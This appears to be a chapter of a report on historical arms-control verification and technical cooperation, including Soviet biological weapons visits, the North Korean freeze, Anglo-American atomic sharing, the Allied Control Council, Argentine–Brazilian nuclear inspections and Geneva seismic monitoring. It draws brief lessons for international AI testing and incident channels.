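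The visitors saw institutes belonging to Biopreparat, which Moscow had set up in 1973 as a civilian front for weapons work. Negotiations over access took so long that the Soviets had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. When the team arrived in January 1991, officials at Obolensk kept it out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs, claiming that quarantine rules applied. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

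In September 1992 the three governments signed an agreement. Russia, which had inherited the programme, said it had stopped all offensive work and would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time. It also opened an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, but the American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators listened. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on there.

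In the next round of visits, in 1993 and 1994, the Americans and British could choose only four sites. Two of these, Berdsk and Omutninsk, shared their location with other organisations of concern. The Russians treated each legal entity as a separate site, so looking next door would have meant giving up a visit elsewhere. The team still found large production halls built to withstand attack, test chambers for airborne germs and space for weapon-filling lines.

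Russia also demanded visits in return, which let it make accusations of its own. When its inspectors asked to see two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, the company agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger at these visits contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the 1972 convention.

At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programmes. Russia did not, and Kelly writes that the presentation it gave that October fell well short of what the others expected. Proposed rules limited each visit to two days. The process ended in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US Secretary of State and received no reply.

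The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites the team saw, and they encouraged President Boris Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. The Russians dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, and other plants turned to civilian work, though this may have been for economic reasons. But the visitors never entered the military sites at the centre of the programme. In 2002, according to Kelly, Western experts still disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

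Kelly was on one side of the dispute, and the visit reports remain classified, but some of his evidence comes from the other side. Kantajan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, escorted visitors for the Soviets and later defected to the United States, where he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. Without the defectors, the visitors would have known much less about which rooms to ask for, and the hosts would have been much more likely to pass.

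### North Korea's two routes to a bomb

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger ones and closed the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, and technicians sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters. In return the United States promised that an international consortium would build two power reactors less suited to producing bomb material, and that North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished.

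The inspectors correctly confirmed the freeze for eight years. In the late 1990s, however, North Korea acquired equipment for enriching uranium, a separate route to a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. North Korea had promised South Korea in 1992 not to build enrichment plants, and the Agreed Framework committed it to carrying out that promise. But the inspectors were there to watch the plutonium facilities, so they would have found the freeze intact whether or not North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere.

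There were signs of trouble from the start. In 1993 North Korea had refused to let inspectors examine two suspected nuclear waste sites, which might have shown how much plutonium it had already made. The 1994 agreement put off that question until the new power reactors were well advanced. In 2000 President Bill Clinton waived a legal requirement to certify that North Korea was not seeking the means to enrich uranium. But American intelligence also thought a tunnel at Kumchang-ri might hide a nuclear plant, and an American team that inspected it in 1999 found it empty.

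American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. They said the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the freeze was over. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, using plutonium. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

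Critics say the freeze rewarded eight years of deception. Its defenders point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make. The small reactor could produce about 6 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, so the freeze prevented about eight bombs' worth. The sealed rods held enough for perhaps five more, which North Korea could not use until it broke the seals. North Korea also never completed two other reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

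The defenders have the better case for those eight years. American intelligence was confident that North Korea had bought enrichment equipment, but in 2007 an official told the Senate that it had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. The enrichment plant that came to light in 2010 showed that North Korea had pursued uranium, but not how far it had got by 2002. North Korea could also complain of American delay, since the consortium poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, a year before they were due to be finished. The freeze was substantial on plutonium but served as cover for the uranium work, so a single verdict on whether it was "real" would be misleading.

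### Signs to look for

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but any of them is a reason to ask how easily a cheat could pass.

- A host refuses access to particular places. At Obolensk the closed rooms included the laboratories where the visitors expected to find weapons work. Pfizer was also reluctant to admit inspectors, so a refusal counts for more when other evidence points to the same rooms.
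- The scope keeps narrowing. Gorbachev's original invitation had no conditions. Within four years the visitors were limited to four sites, a legal definition of each site, and a proposed maximum of two days.
- Nobody acts on the results. The Allies had the commission's own accusations in 1925 and a newspaper exposé in 1926, and withdrew the inspectors in 1927. When this happens, the inspecting side may be the one that wants the cover.
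- Another route to the same end lies outside the arrangement. In North Korea it was uranium, and in Germany it was training and testing abroad. A party can look for such a route before signing, by asking how it would cheat if it were in the other's place.
- The people taking part have no authority. The Russian investigators in Leningrad left the questions to foreign observers. In August 1939 Britain and France sent officers to Moscow to discuss military cooperation against Germany, and Johnson writes that their low rank displeased Stalin. He was already inclined towards a deal with Hitler, and the talks helped him to raise its price.

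## How arrangements end, and how some become permanent

Arrangements can fail even when the parties are sincere, and some become permanent. The United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but a 1946 American law cut Britain off from most of the results. The joint council that the four occupying powers set up to govern Germany broke down in less than three years. Argentina and Brazil turned a few visits to each other's nuclear plants into a permanent inspectorate, and seismologists in Geneva designed a monitoring network that still runs. Politics decided much of this, but so did questions the parties could have settled in advance, such as what their promises meant and who would employ the staff.

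### An alliance without a peacetime plan

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) to finish the atomic bomb, code-named Tube Alloys, as fast as possible. They promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over what the agreement meant.

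Committee members and their technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange research with people working on the same part of the project in the other country. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and running of large plants case by case, and only where sharing would bring the bomb sooner. The large plants were all in the United States, so the strictest rule covered the knowledge Britain would most need after the war.

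In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill went further and agreed that "full collaboration" on both weapons and commercial uses would continue after Japan's defeat, and that neither country could end it alone. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. The American copy turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk mistook "Tube Alloys" for ships' equipment.

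The new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, met in Washington in November 1945 with Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King. They signed a short memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy and asked the committee to work out the details. The committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946 and never worked them out.

### Two readings of one phrase

Britain was planning reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help in building them. Attlee argued that cooperation could not be "full and effective" without a full exchange of information. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, summarises Attlee's case. He said that Britain had been among the first to study the bomb, and had put its effort into the American project on the understanding that the Americans would share the knowledge. In his account, this had left Britain free to concentrate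 on radar and jet engines.

Truman replied that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war, and that he "would not have signed" the new memorandum if anyone had told him it would. He also did not want people to say that, the morning after the three leaders called for international control of atomic energy, he had agreed to help build another atomic plant.

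American officials had further objections, according to a State Department adviser's later history of the dispute (Arneson, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). They did not want plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They also thought the United Nations Charter would require them to register any new agreement, and that publishing it would damage the UN talks on controlling atomic energy.

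Truman was right about the text of the Quebec Agreement. Attlee had a much stronger claim under the Hyde Park paper, which covered military work, applied after the war and could end only by joint agreement. But that paper was a private understanding between two leaders, one of whom had died and the other had left office. According to Acheson's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946), Attlee also pressed Mackenzie King to take a strong position on the disputed phrase. Canada avoided interpreting it.

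Attlee complained that the Americans were still cooperating on uranium supplies, where they gained, but not on engineering, where Britain would gain. Each part of the wartime arrangement lasted as long as the United States, the stronger party, needed it.

### Cut off, then partly let back in

Congress meanwhile wrote the McMahon Act (the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*) without knowing about the Quebec Agreement or the Hyde Park paper. The act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put atomic energy under civilian control and stopped nearly all exchange of information with other countries, including allies. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb.

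Senator Brien McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been flattering Churchill. An exemption for Britain would have been hard to pass, because the public had learned in early 1946 that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the joint project, had spied for the Soviet Union. But because the agreement was secret, nobody in Congress had a reason to try. In June 1947 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in London felt Washington had not kept the agreements it made at Quebec and Hyde Park (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

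The Americans returned to negotiations because they needed uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally. Britain had no large reactors to use its share in and had built up about 3,200 tons, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the committee replaced the Quebec Agreement with an informal understanding, called a *modus vivendi*. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett described it to a congressional committee as "interim in character", meant to last until the world agreed on international control (Lovett, 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*).

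The United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and most of Britain's idle stock. Britain also gave up its say over when America could use the bomb. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine technical areas, which Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor". According to Lovett, the British delegation had arrived with orders not to ship any of its stockpile.

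Six months later, American technical staff visiting Britain reported that the British were making plutonium, apparently for weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) show that Lovett was untroubled, because the United States had got the uranium it wanted. The American members kept the nine areas but decided not to propose any more. Britain had traded away its uranium, the one thing that had made the Americans negotiate, so it had little left to bargain with for a wider exchange.

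Talks in 1949 on fuller cooperation collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to spying for Moscow. In 1951 Congress allowed the government to share some secret data with other nations, subject to a decision by the president and notice to Congress (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 235*, 1951). Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

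In July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement that restored the exchange of weapon designs. Congress had changed the law to permit this only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in building nuclear weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified, and by then it could manage without the exchange. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made American leaders more eager to pool scientific effort. The parties renewed parts of the agreement roughly every ten years until 2024, when they removed the expiry date.

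The scientists Britain had sent to Los Alamos were its best preparation for the rupture. They came home with much of what they needed, though they had gaps in subjects such as the metallurgy of plutonium. Britain's worst failure was that it did not ask the three governments in 1944 to define "full collaboration", or press Roosevelt to tell at least a few leaders in Congress about the arrangement, before the war ended and the Americans no longer needed British help.

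### Four commanders and a veto

The Allied Control Council governed Germany after the surrender in 1945. The American, British, French and Soviet commanders each ruled one occupation zone and jointly decided matters affecting Germany as a whole. These decisions had to be unanimous, so a commander who disliked a proposed policy could block it and go on doing as he pleased in his own zone.

France was the first to use this power heavily. Its government had not taken part in the Potsdam conference of 1945, where the other three settled their plans for Germany, and it opposed anything that might lead to a united German state. The Council still passed many laws, including ones that dissolved the Nazi Party, reopened the courts and regulated telephone charges, because no power had much to lose on these questions.

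Reparations were harder. At Potsdam the powers agreed that each would take reparations from its own zone, and that the Soviet Union would also get a share of surplus industrial equipment from the western zones, partly in exchange for food and raw materials. The Americans and British said they could not strip western factories while the four zones were not pooling their output. In May 1946 the American deputy governor, Lucius Clay, stopped dismantling plants for reparations. In January 1947 the Americans and British merged their zones economically. In a protest to the U.S. State Department (1948), Moscow insisted that nobody had put this merger before the Council.

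The four occupying powers agreed that Germany needed a new currency, since the old one had lost most of its value. During the war the United States had given the Soviet Union printing plates for occupation money, and Soviet forces had printed notes without accounting for them. American officials therefore wanted the four powers to jointly control the printing of new notes in Berlin, while the Soviets wanted to print some in Leipzig, in their own zone. As the talks dragged on, the Americans secretly printed a new currency in the United States and shipped it to Germany. This was a sensible precaution in case the talks failed, but it also meant the Americans were negotiating a joint solution after arranging to act alone.

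The Allied Control Council for Germany broke down on 20 March 1948. The western powers, with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, had just met in London to discuss a government for western Germany. The Soviet commander, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, demanded to know what they had decided, and they answered that the conference had only made recommendations. According to the American political adviser's telegram on the meeting, the Soviets accused the West of using the Council as a "suitable screen" for its own actions (Murphy, 1948, *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State*). The British member replied that the Soviets had not reported what they were doing in their zone either. Sokolovsky read out a prepared statement that the Council no longer existed as an organ of government, closed the meeting and left with his delegation.

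Each charge was largely true. The western powers were planning a separate state, and the Soviets were reshaping their zone without asking anyone. By 1948 all four powers were using the Council as cover, though the U.S. State Department's *Coverage and Organization of the Volume* blames only "Soviet intransigence". After the walkout, the Soviets cancelled the next meetings but still wanted the finance committees to discuss the currency on 24 March. The western powers pulled out of those sessions an hour and a half before the start. They announced their currency reform on 18 June, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin followed, as *Allied Control Council For Germany* recounts.

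### The rooms that stayed open

One office in the Council's building, the Berlin Air Safety Centre, stayed open through the blockade and closed only on 31 December 1990. Officers of all four powers coordinated flights to and from the city there. The four powers also kept guarding Nazi war criminals together at Spandau prison until the last prisoner died in 1987.

The military liaison missions are a closer match for shared evaluation. Under agreements made in 1946 and 1947, the Soviet army and each western army kept a small team of licensed observers in the other's part of Germany. The teams toured the countryside and photographed tanks, airfields and exercises, and each side tolerated the other's team in order to keep its own. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American member, Major Arthur Nicholson, but the missions continued until German reunification.

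None of these bodies needed the four powers to agree about Germany's future. The missions had separate agreements between pairs of commanders, which the Council's collapse did not cancel. Each side would also have felt the loss of these bodies at once, through blocked intelligence or a collision between aircraft. The planned American–Chinese channel for AI incidents could have similar advantages if the two governments gave it its own text and staff, instead of treating it as one item in a dialogue attached to trade talks. It would also need routine traffic, like the flights the air safety officers discussed every day, because a line used only in emergencies gives neither side a daily reason to keep it staffed.

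### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals with ambitious nuclear programmes. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and both resented American attempts to restrict the technology they could buy. In October 1979 they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and the following May their military presidents signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation.

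Each country nevertheless developed uranium enrichment in secret. Argentina announced its plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983, and Brazil announced its success with centrifuges in 1987. Each government told the other country's president before telling the public, which spared him the embarrassment of learning it from the newspapers and allowed him to respond reassuringly.

Civilian presidents then opened the plants to each other. Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina took José Sarney of Brazil to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Sarney received Alfonsín at the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in April 1988. The presidents could not measure uranium on a tour, so the visits verified very little. But the visits committed both leaders in public and made it awkward for either country's armed forces to argue that its plants must stay closed to the other. Technical experts had been meeting in a joint working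 group since 1985.

Brazil's armed forces had been running a nuclear programme outside international inspection, and had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo in the Amazon that looked suitable for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor symbolically sealed the shaft in 1990. That November he and Carlos Menem of Argentina agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material, and in July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it.

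Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants for the agency, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, so the inspectors are the people with the strongest reason to find something wrong. The agency is based in Rio de Janeiro, and both countries pay for it. An agreement with the IAEA, signed in December 1991 and in force since 1994, added international inspectors, which guards against the two countries conspiring to hide something from everyone else.

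The arrangement has not removed the conflict between access and secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant so that IAEA inspectors could not see them, saying it was protecting its technology. Brazil and the IAEA settled on a partial view that let inspectors follow the uranium without examining the machines. Neither Brazil nor Argentina has accepted the IAEA's stricter Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Since 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology have treated membership of ABACC as a provisional substitute for the protocol.

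Critics reasonably object that the joint agency lets Brazil and Argentina avoid closer scrutiny. But it does so openly, and the IAEA still inspects declared material in both countries. Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine is a harder test, because the 1991 agreement allows special procedures for uranium in a submarine's reactor. Brazil began negotiating those procedures with the IAEA in 2022. Argentina takes part in this process, so it can press for terms it would accept from a neighbour.

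### Three trials in Geneva

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva took up a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring. This group had only to work out how countries could exchange data, whereas the conclusions of the 1958 experts were meant to decide whether a test ban was possible. Governments could send scientists without committing themselves to a ban, and even the Reagan administration did so.

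The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials. In late 1984, observatories in 37 countries measured the waves they recorded and sent the figures over the World Meteorological Organization's weather network. The network's lines were built for weather reports and couldn't carry the complete recordings. A seismometer that measures movement in three directions, 40 times a second, with three bytes for each reading, produces 3 × 40 × 3 × 86,400 bytes, or about 31 megabytes, a day. A list of arrival times and wave heights is only a few kilobytes, but anyone who receives it has to trust the person who read the seismogram.

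By the second trial, in spring 1991, better communications let stations send the waveforms themselves. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data and then tried to reconcile their results, which was slow and laborious. For the third trial, in full operation from January 1995, the scientists used a single experimental data centre near Washington. They designed each trial to correct the faults of the one before, and no government had to defend the old design as its negotiating position.

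Negotiations on a full test ban began in Geneva in January 1994, with the group's members advising. States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Its monitoring system adopted the group's main ideas and added instruments that detect radioactive particles and sound waves in the ocean and the air. The data centre moved from the Washington area to Vienna, where it has international staff. Of the 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned, about nine-tenths are working. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton.

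The treaty itself is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory, hosts more than 30 of the network's facilities and said it would keep sharing data. A commission set up in 1996 to prepare for the treaty has run the system ever since.

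Governments are under growing pressure to test nuclear weapons again. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with others, and the following week Vladimir Putin told officials to draft proposals on possible test preparations. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American official who had opposed extending New START, accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China denied it. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, said that its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that it can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more.

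That statement could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. DiNanno said that China had muffled its explosions, and even the tenfold muffling that American scientists accepted in 1959 would raise the detection threshold from 500 tons to about 5,000. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such doubts, but states can demand one only once the treaty is in force. The commission has kept the instruments running for thirty years, but it still cannot use this power, the most intrusive it was given.

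### What held and what gave way

| | Was there a common enemy? | Did it have a home of its own? | Could one party do without the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Policy Committee | Germany and Japan, defeated in 1945 | no: the plants and most records were American | the United States could, except for uranium |
| Allied Control Council | Germany, defeated before it began | a building, but each commander controlled his own zone | yes, each could run its zone alone |
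| Argentina and Brazil | none, though both resented outside controls | yes, a joint agency from 1991 | neither could reassure itself alone |
| Geneva seismologists | none | an experimental data centre, later one in Vienna | the United States could do much alone, most others little |

The loss of a common enemy explains why the wartime arrangements weakened, but not why they ended as they did. Britain and the United States soon had a new common enemy in the Soviet Union, but they did not resume exchanging weapon designs until 1958. Their shared fear gave them a reason to cooperate but did not settle what each owed the other.

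Ownership made more difference. When the United States stopped sharing, the plants, the staff and the law that governed them were all American, so it could end the exchange by refusing requests. Winding up ABACC would require closing an office, dismissing staff of both nationalities and renegotiating the agreement with the IAEA. But having its own premises protects an institution only from neglect, and the Control Council's members walked out even though it had a fine building.

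The network of AI testing institutes is closer to the wartime committee in this respect. Britain and Singapore own the testing platforms that members have used, and governments pay their own teams. If a large member left, it would take its software support, prompts and experts with it. The members could cheaply set up a small joint secretariat to keep the agreed test sets, results and code, under rules that say what a departing member may take and what it must leave behind. Secret questions about weapons would have to stay with national governments.

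Mutual need is the best predictor of the three because it also explains which parts of a failed arrangement survived. The need for uranium kept the Combined Policy Committee going, and the need to manage air traffic kept the Berlin centre open. A party that fears a rupture can therefore ask who would be harmed if each component stopped. Components whose loss would hurt everyone deserve their own agreement and budget, so that a dispute over the rest does not end them too.

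### Does technical work build political trust?

Supporters of scientific exchange often argue that experts who work together build trust that later spreads to their governments. Sceptics reply that governments allow such work only after they have begun to trust each other, so people mistake a result of better relations for their cause.

Political trust between Argentina and Brazil started their technical work, as the sceptics would expect. The two countries settled their river dispute before they signed the nuclear agreement, and their presidents ordered the visits. But the technical work then supported a much more demanding commitment than the presidents could have made at the outset. In 1980 the countries had no way to check each other's enrichment plants, and by 1991 they had people who knew the plants and each other.

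The wartime bomb project is evidence against the optimistic idea that technical cooperation builds trust between governments. British and American scientists worked together closely, but their governments were quarrelling within a year of victory. Joint work also gave spies access, and the discovery of Nunn May and Fuchs damaged trust more than friendships between scientists could repair. The Berlin air safety officers cooperated for 45 years, through the Soviet blockade, the building of the Wall and crises that brought their governments close to war over the city.

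The Geneva trials fit neither claim well. Scientists from the two blocs held the first one in 1984, when relations between the superpowers were very bad, so trust was not a precondition. Their work also did not persuade governments to stop testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the end of the Cold War explains both better than any progress in seismology. But once governments wanted a treaty, they finished it in under three years, and a prototype of its monitoring system was already running. In 1958 the negotiators had only a design on paper, which new data undermined within months.

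Technical cooperation seems to build less trust than its supporters hope, but it shortens the delay between a change of political mood and a verifiable agreement. That is a good reason to fund it while relations are poor. Four cases cannot prove this, and people remember the trials that led to a treaty better than the ones that led nowhere. For example, the American–Russian information barrier for plutonium was technically well advanced by 2002, but the two governments never returned to it.
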